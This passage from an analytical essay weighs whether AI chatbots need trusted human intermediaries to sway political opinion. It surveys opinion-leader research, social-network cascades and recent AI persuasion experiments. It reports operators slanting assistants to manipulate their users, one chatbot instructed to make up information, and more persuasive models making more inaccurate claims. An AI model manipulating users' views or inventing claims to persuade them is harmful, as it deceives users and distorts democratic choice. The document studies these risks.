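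Users' trust in a chatbot may not extend to every subject. In Decatur, each subject had its own opinion leaders, and people who rely on a chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets may still ask a brother-in-law about the election. Competition could also limit manipulation. If users catch one company slanting its assistant's answers, they can switch to another, much as Simon and Altay expect audiences to abandon a news source that deceives them.

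### A chatbot and the five advantages of personal contact

Lazarsfeld and his co-authors saw five advantages in personal contact, which can serve as a more detailed test of whether a machine can do an opinion leader's job. For most of the five, the answer depends on whether a campaign's chatbot has approached a stranger or a user has opened a familiar assistant.

A colleague who complains about the rail line over lunch appears to have no political purpose. An AI assistant that somebody opens for help with a letter looks much more like that colleague than a chatbot that a campaign has built to argue against the line. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023), people wrote with an assistant that favoured one opinion, and their views shifted although they were largely unaware of its slant. The influence was strong among people who often accepted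 its suggestions. The researchers doubt that new information or convincing arguments can fully explain the shift, and think that some of the influence came from what people did as they wrote.

So an assistant that people consult about something else may not feel like propaganda, but whether it is depends on who controls it. Unlike the colleague at lunch, an operator who has slanted an assistant has a campaign to serve, and on the hidden-influence account the operator is manipulating the assistant's users. The assistant also has fewer natural openings than the colleague, because people expect a lunch conversation to wander, but a chatbot that brought up the rail line in the middle of a recipe would seem odd.

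Chatbots adapt well to resistance. If a user shrugs off the cost of the line, a chatbot can switch to traffic at once, and it has more facts to draw on than most colleagues. But it may know very little about the person. In the first experiment by Chen, Kalla and Le, the median conversation lasted seven turns, with 68 words from the participant and 614 from the chatbot, which is much more one-sided than a lunch conversation. A text chatbot also can't see when a user looks bored, and it can leave the subject until tomorrow only if the user comes back. Users do come back to a familiar assistant, which may also have a record of what they said before.

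**Rewards for agreeing.** Katz describes the circle of family and friends as both a network of information and a source of social pressure. A chatbot can easily supply information, but it has trouble applying social pressure because the conversation is usually private and the user's friends won't learn what was said. It can praise the user for agreeing, but it can't make the user more popular with those friends. Fake crowds of the kind DiResta describes come closer to group pressure, at least for people who care what strangers online think.

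Privacy may sometimes help a chatbot persuade. A member of a club that opposes a rail line can explore the case for it with a chatbot without losing friends. But a change of mind may not last once the member returns to the club, where all the social pressure is to oppose the line.

People have more reason to trust an AI assistant they use regularly than a campaign's chatbot, which is unfamiliar and has an obvious interest in persuading them. They have seen the assistant get many answers right, but that record is mostly evidence of competence. A man who can tell whether his sister has anything to gain from what she tells him can't tell whether a company's instructions to its software serve the company's interests. The company can also change the model behind a familiar name, in which case the user's good experiences were with a different system.

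An assistant can help people act without changing their minds, by finding the polling station, explaining the form and sending a reminder. Zu describes this procedural help as a large part of what makes chatbots political intermediaries. It makes voting easier for people who already half intend to vote, but they can ignore a chatbot's reminder without offending anyone, whereas turning down a neighbour's lift may offend the neighbour. This difference matters less online, where an assistant can fill in a petition or donation form and leave the user with one button to press.

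### What each view predicts

The views lead to different expectations about what would happen outside a laboratory:

| View | Cold contact by an AI system | "AI" label on the message | Familiarity with the system | Where campaigns spend money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human intermediaries are needed | Few people respond, and fewer believe it | Lowers belief further, unless a trusted person vouches for the message | Helps little | Local organisers, endorsements, well-connected people |
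| AI bypasses them | Changes minds once a conversation starts | Does little harm, because the arguments are the same | Helps little | Chatbots, and advertising that brings people to them |
| AI recruits them | Fails with the public, but wins over some people who have an audience | Exposes an invented person, but drops off when a human repeats the message | Helps little with the public | Influencers, planted material, fake personas |
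| AI replaces them | Works poorly if the system is unknown | Does little harm, and may help if people trust AI | Helps a great deal | Control of assistants, or material that assistants will repeat |

The predictions about labels will be hard to check in one-to-one conversations, where they matter most. Ingram doubts that anyone could enforce labelling rules there. Spending is also an imperfect guide to which methods work, since campaigns can waste money.

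Several of these views can be true together. A campaign may need human intermediaries and use AI to recruit them, so the views that stress need and recruitment differ mainly in how reassuring they are. A campaign can also combine recruitment with bypass by paying influencers to send their followers to its chatbot. Replacement can work through people as well. If the colleague everybody asks about pensions consults an AI assistant before answering, one slanted answer may reach the whole office as that colleague's advice.

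The bypass case most directly contradicts the view that human intermediaries are needed. If an unfamiliar chatbot with a clear AI label can find a large audience and change its mind, trusted people at most make manipulation easier. The replacement case conflicts with that view less, because on both views audiences must trust the speaker, and the only disagreement is whether the speaker can be a machine. Neither bypass nor replacement requires a human intermediary, but only replacement requires trust. Researchers could test between the two by presenting the same arguments through an assistant that participants use every day and through one they have never heard of. A large difference in persuasion would favour replacement, and no difference would favour bypass.

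Even if that experiment clearly supported bypass, it would show only that AI can change beliefs without a trusted person's help. A chatbot might convince strangers by argument alone, but most of them might never have started the conversation unless a friend had told them to.

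## Whether influence between people really runs through opinion leaders

The views that AI needs trusted people, recruits them or takes their place all assume that these people strongly influence what others think. If they don't, a campaign would gain little by winning them over or replacing them with AI. Critics questioned the two-step flow soon after *Personal Influence* appeared. Researchers have since tested parts of it using simulations, records of millions of social media posts, and experiments on voters and villagers.

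### Early objections

People often get news directly from the media. In *Diffusion of Knowledge of the Major News Story* (1960), Paul Deutschmann and Wayne Danielson reported how Americans had first learned of events such as President Eisenhower's stroke. Most had heard from television, radio or a newspaper. Deutschmann and Danielson urged caution about applying the two-step hypothesis to how news first spreads.

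Their findings are about how people receive a message, though, not whether they accept it. A voter who hears on the radio that a rail line will cost 4 billion pounds may still ask a colleague whether that is a lot. The original hypothesis covered both receiving and accepting a message, and the findings are evidence against only the first part.

The evidence on who had influenced whom was also weak. Even in Decatur, where the researchers tried to trace the people behind each decision, they relied on the women's memories, and a talk with a sister may be easier to remember than a newspaper paragraph. The sociologist Todd Gitlin pointed out in *Media Sociology: The Dominant Paradigm* (1978) that more than half of the women's changes of opinion on public affairs involved no personal contact that they could recall.

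Gitlin's larger complaint was that Katz and Lazarsfeld counted influence only when individuals had recently changed their minds. This method misses the influence of a newspaper that keeps its readers' opinions as they are or settles which subjects they argue about. If every paper treats the rail line as a question of cost, two friends who argue about the cost over lunch are influencing each other on a question the papers chose.

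### A simulated population

Some people may well influence those around them, but even a perfect record of who influenced whom in Decatur would not have shown that such people determine what a whole town or country comes to think. Watts and Dodds (2007), in *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation*, used computer simulations to find out when they would.

Their basic model has 10,000 people, each of whom must choose between two options, such as opposing a rail line (A) and supporting it (B). Everybody starts with A. Each person influences a certain number of others, whom the program picks at random, and people who influence many others are also open to influence from many. A person switches to B when enough of their contacts have done so:

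person *i* switches to B if *bᵢ* ≥ *φᵢ*

Here *bᵢ* is the share of the person's contacts who have switched, and *φᵢ* is the person's threshold. Watts and Dodds called the 10% of people who influenced the most others "influentials". They then switched one person to B, let the change spread until nobody else switched, and counted how many people had switched. They called each chain of switches a cascade and repeated the process many times with new networks.

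The average threshold in the main results was 0.18. At that threshold, a person switches once at least 18% of their contacts have. Someone with five contacts therefore needs only one of them to switch (20%), while someone with six needs two, because one is only about 17%. When the average person in the simulation influenced three others, the influentials influenced about six, so a single convert could rarely get them to switch.

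A large cascade therefore depends on people who will switch once one of their contacts has. If enough of them are linked to one another, a change that reaches any of them can spread through the whole group and then to the rest of the population. If people have very few contacts, the change cannot spread far. If they have very many, nearly everyone waits for several contacts to switch, so the change doesn't get started. Almost anybody could start a large cascade, but only when the number of contacts falls between these extremes. Watts and Dodds compare this with a forest fire, whose size depends on the wind and the dryness of the wood and hardly at all on the spark.

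Influentials started larger cascades than other people, but the difference was usually small. When people had an average of three contacts, influentials directly influenced twice as many people, yet their cascades were barely larger than average. They were also not especially common among the early converts who kept a cascade going. Cascades spread mostly through easily influenced people who influenced other easily influenced people.

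Watts and Dodds then changed the model in ways that might have helped the influentials. In one version, the best-connected person influenced 119 others instead of 12. Where the network had only just enough links for large cascades, such "hyperinfluentials" started cascades more than ten times the average size. But their cascades were still smaller, on average, than those ordinary people started in the more equal network, because easily influenced people now had fewer contacts to pass the change to. In another version, people belonged to groups, and under some conditions influentials started smaller cascades than average people, because well-connected people tended to know other well-connected people, who were hard to influence.

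Another version of the model dropped the threshold and treated influence like an infection, with each contact having the same independent chance of passing it on. This made influentials easier to sway than other people because they had more contacts. Their advantage in starting cascades was still smaller than their advantage in number of contacts.

Watts and Dodds describe their models as "neither realistic nor exhaustive" and leave it to evidence from real populations to settle how much influentials matter. The simulations exclude media figures such as Oprah Winfrey, so they offer little guidance on whether an operator should recruit a radio host with 50,000 listeners. They also leave out differences in trust. A sister counts exactly as much as an acquaintance, and influentials are defined by the number of people they influence. The simulations weaken the case for seeking out well-connected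 people, but they do not test whether a trusted person is more persuasive than a stranger.

If real populations resemble the model, an operator who could cheaply approach thousands of people would have little need to identify leaders. Approaching people at random would eventually reach some who are easily persuaded, and they would pass the message on. The operator would still depend on intermediaries, but they would be ordinary people who did not know they were important.

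### What spread on Twitter

Twitter gave researchers a public record of who followed whom and who had posted which link first. *Everyone's an Influencer* (Bakshy, Hofman and colleagues, 2011) tracked 74 million postings of links by 1.6 million users over two months in 2009. It counted a posting as influenced if the user followed an account that had already posted the same link. Most links were not reposted, and the average cascade contained 1.14 people, including the one who started it, or about one repost for every seven links.

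The researchers then tried to predict which users would set off large cascades. The useful predictors were a user's number of followers and how often those followers had reposted the user's links before. The predictions were almost exactly right on average for groups of similar users, but they explained only about a third of the variation among individual users. Large cascades usually started with users who had many followers and had often been reposted, but most such users did not start any. Even the most promising group, with more than 1,870 followers and about six reposts per link in the past, could expect only about nine further posts. Ratings of how interesting the linked pages were did not improve the predictions.

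Bakshy and colleagues also worked out which users a marketer should pay. They assumed a price of one cent per follower for each post, plus a fixed cost for finding and signing up each user. With no fixed cost, the least influential users produced over fifteen times as many reposts per dollar as the most influential. At $100 per user, people of roughly average influence were the best value. The most influential users became the best value only when the fixed cost reached about $1,000.

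That calculation bears on the argument that AI will recruit trusted people, because AI can reduce the fixed cost most. An operator with an AI system might do better to enlist thousands of ordinary users than a few stars, although each extra recruit could expose the campaign. The calculation is hypothetical, however, and the researchers warn that a marketer's material may spread differently from links that users choose for themselves.

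*The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks* (Goel, Watts and Goldstein, 2012) reports the same shortage of long chains across seven online products and kinds of content, including news stories on Twitter, an online game and a paid telephone service. In all seven, only 1% to 6% of adopters were more than one step away from somebody who had started independently. One or two huge cascades could in principle have outweighed all those that died out, but the researchers found none.

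To find enough large cascades to study, Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, collected about a billion of them from a year of Twitter posts. About 99% of all posts of an item came from the person who introduced it or from that person's direct followers. Only one cascade in 4,000 reached 100 people. For these, the researchers measured how far the item had really passed from person to person:

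structural virality = total distance between all pairs of people in the cascade ÷ number of pairs

The distance between two people is the number of reposting links that separate them. If 100 people repost an item directly from one singer, any two of them are two links apart, and the average distance across all pairs, including those with the singer, is just under 2. If the item instead passes down a single line of 101 people, each reposting it from the one before, the average is 34.

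Even the most popular videos and pictures, with 10,000 reposts or more, had a typical value below 3. Most of their popularity came from one or a few accounts with very large followings, a pattern the researchers call a broadcast. Petitions did pass from person to person, with typical values of 7 or 8, perhaps because few large accounts post them. The number of people an item reached was essentially uncorrelated with how viral its path was for pictures and videos, and only weakly correlated for news.

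A message that starts with a few unknown people very rarely reaches millions through friends passing it on, so anyone who wants a mass audience needs a broadcaster. Whether this supports the two-step flow depends on the kind of broadcaster. A singer with ten million followers can reach about as many people as a television channel, but fans may trust the singer in a way they would never trust a channel, and repost records don't measure trust. The records are also old. Many social media feeds now recommend posts from accounts users do not follow, so ranking software can give an unknown account an audience that once required a famous one.

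Reposting is also a narrow kind of influence. As Bakshy and colleagues acknowledge, someone who passes on a link has not necessarily changed a political opinion. Their method also overstates influence when two followers with similar tastes found the same link separately, and it misses conversations away from Twitter. Longer chains may be common offline. Watts and Dodds cite a study of word-of-mouth recommendations in which 90% of the chains had more than one step.

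### Friends and turnout

Records of who posted what cannot fully separate influence from similarity, but an experiment can. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) reports one run on Facebook on the day of the 2010 US congressional elections. According to National Geographic's *A 61-million-person experiment on Facebook*, 98% of adult users saw a message at the top of their feed encouraging them to vote, with a button for telling friends they had voted and pictures of friends who had already pressed it. One small group saw the message without the pictures of friends, and another saw no message.

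The researchers checked about 6 million of the users against public voting records. The message with friends' pictures raised turnout by about 0.4 percentage points, while the message without them had no measurable effect. This is a direct sign that familiar people can make an impersonal message work, even when they do nothing except let Facebook show their faces.

The message also affected people through their friends. In *Social influence and political mobilization*, Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) estimate that it produced about 60,000 extra voters directly in 2010 and 280,000 more through friends. Nearly all of the effect through friends was between "close friends", meaning people who interacted a great deal on Facebook and who Bond and colleagues thought were more likely to know each other face to face.

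Jones and colleagues repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election, this time checking 15 million users against voting records. They tested the banner at the top of the page separately from the stories further down reporting which friends had voted. Users assigned to receive both were 0.24 percentage points more likely to vote than users who received neither. Each close friend in the banner group added another 0.10 points to a user's likelihood of voting. The stories further down had no detectable effect on friends.

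A close friend's banner thus had less than half the effect of a user's own banner and stories. The total effect through friends was larger only because the average user had about five close friends, each adding 0.10 points, for a total of 0.50. On that basis the researchers estimated 90,000 extra votes from the direct effect and 180,000 through friends. These figures are uncertain. The margin of error on the direct effect ran from 0.03 to 0.44 points, or about 11,000 to 160,000 votes by the same arithmetic.

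Opinion leaders had no special part in either experiment. Facebook showed its message to almost everyone, and ordinary users and the few people closest to them then influenced each other. The results are good evidence that close ties matter, but they don't provide any evidence that a few well-placed people control which messages reach other people.

A third experiment looked at friends who make the appeal themselves. Schein, Vafa and colleagues, in *Assessing the Effects of Friend-to-Friend Texting on Turnout* (2021), studied Outvote, an app that helps people text their friends urging them to vote. *A Digital Field Experiment Reveals Large Effects* explains the problem with randomly choosing which contacts volunteers should text. Volunteers would end up texting bosses and ex-boyfriends, who might take the message for spam, and the study would then measure the effect of spam.

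Outvote instead randomised one part of its own system before the 2018 midterm elections and let its users behave as they normally would. This made the data messier. Some people assigned to receive a text never got one, others got one despite being assigned not to, and the researchers could not always tell correctly who had voted. After correcting for these problems, they estimated that a friend's text raised turnout about as much as a canvasser's visit, according to Columbia's Data Science Institute.

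That is a striking result for a text message, because research on turnout has long favoured face-to-face canvassing over mail, phone calls and other impersonal methods (Northeastern University, 2026). When the sender is a friend, a cheap method seems to work as well as an expensive one. But volunteers have a limited number of friends, and Schein's *Friend-to-Friend Texting Increases Voter Turnout*, an article from the 2020 campaign, warns that large parts of the electorate may not be in any volunteer's phone.

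Voting is also unusually easy to ask of a friend. Most people already think they should vote, so a friend only has to remind them or make them feel awkward about staying at home. The turnout experiments support the claim that trusted people help turn an existing intention into action, but they do not measure whether a friend could change someone's mind about a candidate or a rail line.

### Passing on information and opinions

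The best evidence that some people are much better messengers than others comes from Indian villages. In *Using Gossips to Spread Information* (2019), Abhijit Banerjee, Arun Chandrasekhar, Esther Duflo and Matthew Jackson asked villagers who among them would be good at spreading news. In 521 villages in the state of Haryana, they then told a few people in each village about monthly vaccination camps. In some villages these were people their neighbours had named, and in others the researchers picked them at random. The villages that used the named people had 22% more children vaccinated each month.

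Some people were especially good at spreading news, and their neighbours knew who they were. But villages with randomly chosen messengers had about four-fifths as many vaccinations as villages where neighbours had named the messengers. Some of the vaccinated children would have gone to the camps anyway, but nothing suggests that the news could travel only through the named people.

The villagers had also named good gossips, who are not always the people they trust most. In a separate trial by the same researchers in 213 villages in Karnataka, gossips spread news of a free raffle more widely than respected elders did. For simple and useful news, the number of people a messenger talks to may matter more than the messenger's standing. A parent can easily check the date of a vaccination camp and has little reason to suspect a motive, whereas advice about whom to vote for is harder to check and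 gives more reason for suspicion.

James Druckman, Matthew Levendusky and Audrey McLain tested in *No Need to Watch* (2018) whether partisan television channels in the United States, which have fairly small audiences, can influence people who don't watch them. They showed partisan programmes to some participants but not others, then brought them together in small groups to talk. People who had not watched changed their opinions after talking with people who had. How much they changed depended on the group, particularly on whether it contained supporters of one party or both.

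This experiment shows the two-step flow affecting opinions and, unlike the Erie County and Decatur studies, it chose the viewers at random. The viewers who passed the message on were ordinary participants rather than opinion leaders, and the researchers had chosen who would talk with whom. The result suggests that people without special standing can pass on a partisan message in conversation to others who never saw it. It does not show how often such conversations happen when researchers don't arrange them.

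### Strangers and advertisements

If trust matters, strangers should be less persuasive than people the audience trusts. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Kalla and Broockman's analysis of 49 field experiments, put the average effect on candidate choice at zero, with two kinds of exception. Some campaigns persuaded people when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign had spent heavily on finding voters who might be open to persuasion. Others had an effect when they contacted voters long before the election and researchers measured the result immediately, but that effect faded.

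Political advertisements persuade people only slightly. In *The Small Effects of Political Advertising* (2020), Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. On average, an advertisement moved opinions of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting intentions by about 0.7 percentage points. These effects varied very little with conditions such as the sponsor, the audience and how close the election was.

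It is tempting to set these figures beside the experiments with friends and conclude that friends persuade where strangers fail. The outcomes are different, however:

| Outcome | Friends, neighbours and discussion partners | Strangers, media and advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| Turnout | 0.10 points for each close friend in the Facebook banner group; a friend's text does about as well as a canvasser's visit | Canvassers raise turnout; Facebook's message without friends' pictures had no measurable effect |
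| Uptake of information | 22% more vaccinations when good gossips, and not random villagers, have the news | Most people hear major news directly from the media |
| Change of opinion | People who had not watched partisan television shifted after talking with people who had | About zero on candidate choice from campaign contact; about 0.7 points on voting intentions from an advertisement |

Strangers who knock on doors can get people to vote but can rarely change whom they vote for. Friends might have the same difficulty. A fair test would ask some people to argue for a candidate with their friends and others to argue for the same candidate with strangers. None of these experiments did that, so the claim that a trusted person can change political opinions that a stranger cannot has weaker evidence behind it than the claim about turnout. The claim about opinions is also the one that matters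 most to the argument about manipulation.

The evidence that trusted relationships make a message more effective is stronger than the evidence that a message needs opinion leaders to succeed. People hear news directly, randomly chosen villagers can spread it, and a politician's advertisement shifts a few votes without anyone vouching for it. A close friend can add to the effect, but most people have only a few close friends, so a campaign that relies on friendship has to work through an enormous number of ordinary people. An operator who can reach a hundred million people directly may prefer to do that, even if the effect on each person is much weaker.

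## Whether AI can change minds without being trusted first

People who think AI needs trusted intermediaries expect listeners to discount what strangers tell them. If they are right, a chatbot that nobody has vouched for should persuade people only weakly, even when it has their full attention. Paid experiments are a good way to test this because they measure only whether participants accept what they read.

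### How far one conversation moves people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Each participant rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, then rated it again. Participants could stop after two rounds of messages and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven rounds and nine minutes.

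GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 moved opinions by about 9 to 12 points relative to a control group. Some of this effect came from conversation itself, since talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%. A month after participants talked with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect on their opinions remained.

The researchers also tested what makes a model persuasive. They estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add about 1.6 points. Post-training, in which developers adjust how a finished model behaves, mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size but with different post-training differed by 3.5 points in their effect on opinions. In another test, they built a second model to predict how far each possible reply would shift a participant's opinion. The chatbot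 drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one predicted to shift it most. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, matching the older version of GPT-4o.

Personal information made much less difference. Giving models a participant's starting opinion and reasons, and in some cases details such as age and party, added only 0.4 points on average. That is a little surprising if people are persuasive because they know their listeners well. However, a list of facts about a person captures much less than a long, close relationship does, and even a chatbot without those facts can adapt to what a participant says during the conversation.

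Chatbots can change opinions of candidates, which ought to be harder to move than opinions of policies. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland. Before the 2024 American election, a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters towards her by about 4 points on a 100-point scale. One that favoured Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters towards him by about 1.5 points. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. Canvassers rarely change opinions that much, although Kalla and Broockman found some early effects that later faded.

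Chen, Kalla and Le made a more direct comparison with ordinary campaigning. In August 2025, they showed some Americans a 30- to 60-second campaign video in favour of lower college fees for undocumented immigrants, and had others discuss the policy with a chatbot. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3. On the minimum wage, the chatbots moved 13.6% of people, against an estimated 5.9% for a video that the researchers had tested in an earlier experiment. In November they tested newer models, without a video for comparison. Average effects ranged from 11.8 points for Grok 4 to 18.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of the chatbots' advantage over video may have come from the extra time, since participants spent longer with a chatbot than with a one-minute video.

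### Expert humans as the benchmark

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models are more persuasive than skilled people. They ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. Software matched each participant with either a person or an AI model without revealing which. In three of the experiments, the persuader argued for one of ten British policy positions, and the control group chatted with an AI model about a nonpolitical topic.

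The researchers recruited skilled human persuaders and gave them reasons to try hard. They ran a three-week knockout tournament among 1,154 members of the public and invited roughly the top tenth to face the AI. They also hired 19 canvassers from a fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations, and 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions that everyone would argue, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

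| Persuaders | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them argue with the AI and read its instructions. It also showed them how far each of their own earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point in its place. They came back with 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness did not rise significantly. (The AI's lead of 4.1 points comes from that experiment alone. On the same basis, it had led the uncoached debaters by 6.0.)

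Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments, and even the best, a coached debater, was 4 points behind the AI. Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48% of those who talked with the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with human persuaders, depending on the persuader group.

The AI did lose its lead when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally sent 294 words within a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to send 54. Under these limits, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters, with a margin of error of less than 2 points either way. There was also no visible penalty for being a machine, though participants did not know for certain that it was one.

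### Why the amount of information seems to matter

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI was more persuasive because it made more factual claims, meaning statements that somebody could check, such as "the rail line will cost 4 billion pounds", rather than opinions such as "the rail line is a disgrace". The unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation and the restricted AI about 12. Across the 13 sets of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far they moved opinion. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between AI and people.

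Participants' ratings fit this explanation. Restricting the AI lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each. Their sense of being understood fell by only 7 points, and they found the restricted AI more human.

The 2025 experiments had pointed the same way. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. The effect was smaller still when models were told to appeal to the participant's moral values or to use deep canvassing, in which a persuader listens without judgement and swaps personal stories. Those methods are closer to what a friend might do, but they worked less well than facts and evidence when an unfamiliar chatbot used them.

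Nobody had introduced the speaker or vouched for it, yet the increase from 12 to 37 claims was associated with a further 4.2 points of persuasion. The extra claims should have made little difference if participants had dismissed most of what an unknown speaker told them.

The claims probably had diminishing returns. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. At that rate, 25 extra claims would have added 7.5 points, well above the 4.2 points measured in the later experiment.

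But participants still took a good deal on trust. Mercier's exception covers arguments that listeners can follow for themselves, but a reader can't confirm a figure for the cost of a rail line by reasoning alone. In the 2026 experiments, participants were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied when a larger share of its claims was false, and false claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones. Participants seem to have believed a fluent stranger by default, and they may have done so more readily in a paid academic study than they would with an unknown account that messaged them at home. The experiments therefore show that AI can persuade people without a relationship or a reputation, but not that it can do so without any trust.

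In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information. Its share of false claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. Still, accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. About 30% of claims were inaccurate under the combination of model and instructions that the researchers expected to persuade best, compared with an average of 16%. Participants could not tell that claims were inaccurate, so a manipulator runs little risk of being caught by them, at least during the conversation.

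Some of the evidence does not fit the claim-counting explanation. Chen, Kalla and Le gave chatbots the same instruction to rely on information and found no overall benefit. In their November experiment, the instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. They also had a language model rate nearly 5,000 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Heavy use of sources and numbers was not associated with changes of opinion. Suggestions for action, such as signing a petition, had the strongest association, but a chatbot may suggest a petition only once the user has begun to agree. The limits on the AI in the 2026 study also changed several things together, since shorter and slower messages give a reader more time to think of objections.

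### Donations, and what was left months later

In the fourth experiment of the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations because people can change a survey answer without giving up any money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from Appco UK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. The AI model was instructed to explain what individual donations achieve.

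Compared with a control group that had talked about something else, people who talked to a canvasser gave nearly 7p more and people who talked to the AI gave about 21p more. The AI persuaded a larger share of people to donate and also got more from each donor. This is not what we would expect if people needed a push from someone they trust before they act, but the stakes were very low, since participants were giving away money they had only just received. The canvassers and the AI also both spoke for Save the Children, a famous charity, so people may have trusted the AI because they trusted the charity.

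Most of the effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers asked participants from the first three experiments about the same issues again, usually ten months after the conversation. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment got another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither kind of persuader had a detectable effect on what they gave.

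An AI system that talks to people about a subject once will therefore have only a small effect on their views by the following year, although a larger one than an expert stranger would have. Friends and colleagues can raise a subject repeatedly, an advantage that none of these experiments could measure. A colleague who dislikes the rail line, for example, can bring it up every week until the vote.

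### Telling people who is speaking

Comparing an AI with a human debater is an indirect way to study trust, because the two differ in many other respects. Researchers can test trust more directly by keeping the words or the chatbot the same and changing only the source cue (information about who is speaking). If persuasion depends on trust, a less trusted source should persuade people less.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a short AI-written case for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written it, some were told that a human policy expert had, and others saw no label. Most of those who saw a label believed it. On average, the messages raised support by nearly 10 points,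 and the AI label made no significant difference. It lowered persuasion by about 1 point compared with the human label, with a margin of error from a 2.9-point loss to a 0.8-point gain. Older participants, however, responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

The experiment's conditions made it fairly easy for labels to have an effect, because the word "expert" is itself a recommendation and few people had strong feelings about the policies. Participants also read one message rather than holding a conversation.

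Conspiracy beliefs are harder to change. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had GPT-4o argue with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held. Half thought they were talking with an AI, and the rest with an "expert". Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, and the description of the speaker made no significant difference. But the researchers never said the expert was human, and in later comments only 45% of that group clearly described a human, while 21% suspected an AI.

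*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result for conspiracy theories about COVID-19. The researchers explicitly told some participants that they were debating a person, such as a journalist or a communication student, although everyone was talking with the same chatbot. Confidence in the theories fell by about 7 points among participants who knew they were talking with an AI and by about 13 among those who thought it was a human. Participants also judged the supposed human to be more neutral, which seemed to explain part of the difference.

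The researchers left out 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. If suspicious people are also harder to persuade, this could make the human label look more persuasive than it is, though the excluded participants had started with similar levels of belief. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people care more about the source when their own health is at stake, and that the public may have grown warier of chatbots since the earlier experiment. If health is the exception, trust matters most on a subject where people have long had a trusted person to ask. Even so, the chatbot that participants knew was an AI reduced their confidence in the theories, while the control group's confidence did not change.

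A label can also link an AI to a rival country. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) introduced the same chatbot to 403 Americans as either the American "DiscoveryAI" or the Chinese "ZhengheAI". The chatbot then argued against each participant's view on either government surveillance or whether social media makes people stupid. Participants moved about 10 points towards the chatbot's position, and its stated nationality made no detectable difference. They did not argue back more against the Chinese version, and only 10 of their 1,209 messages disparaged the chatbot or its origin.

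Before the conversation, participants had nevertheless rated the Chinese chatbot lower on what the researchers call human-like trust, which covers kindness and integrity. But they gave it equal ratings for how well it would work, and their belief in its competence appears to have been enough for it to persuade them. That might not have been enough if the argument had been about Taiwan, where a Chinese company's motive would be much easier to imagine.

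### Telling people what the speaker wants

A warning about motives has a clearer effect than a label. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) asked ChatGPT to correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before the conversation, some participants read that the model's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The strongest version added facts about political donations and statements by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

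Without any message, participants' agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest message, it fell by 0.86, or 28% less. The share of people who completely reversed their view was 34% without a message and 22% with the strongest one. Participants who had seen the strongest message also wrote more and argued more, whereas people who distrust a speaker might be expected to disengage.

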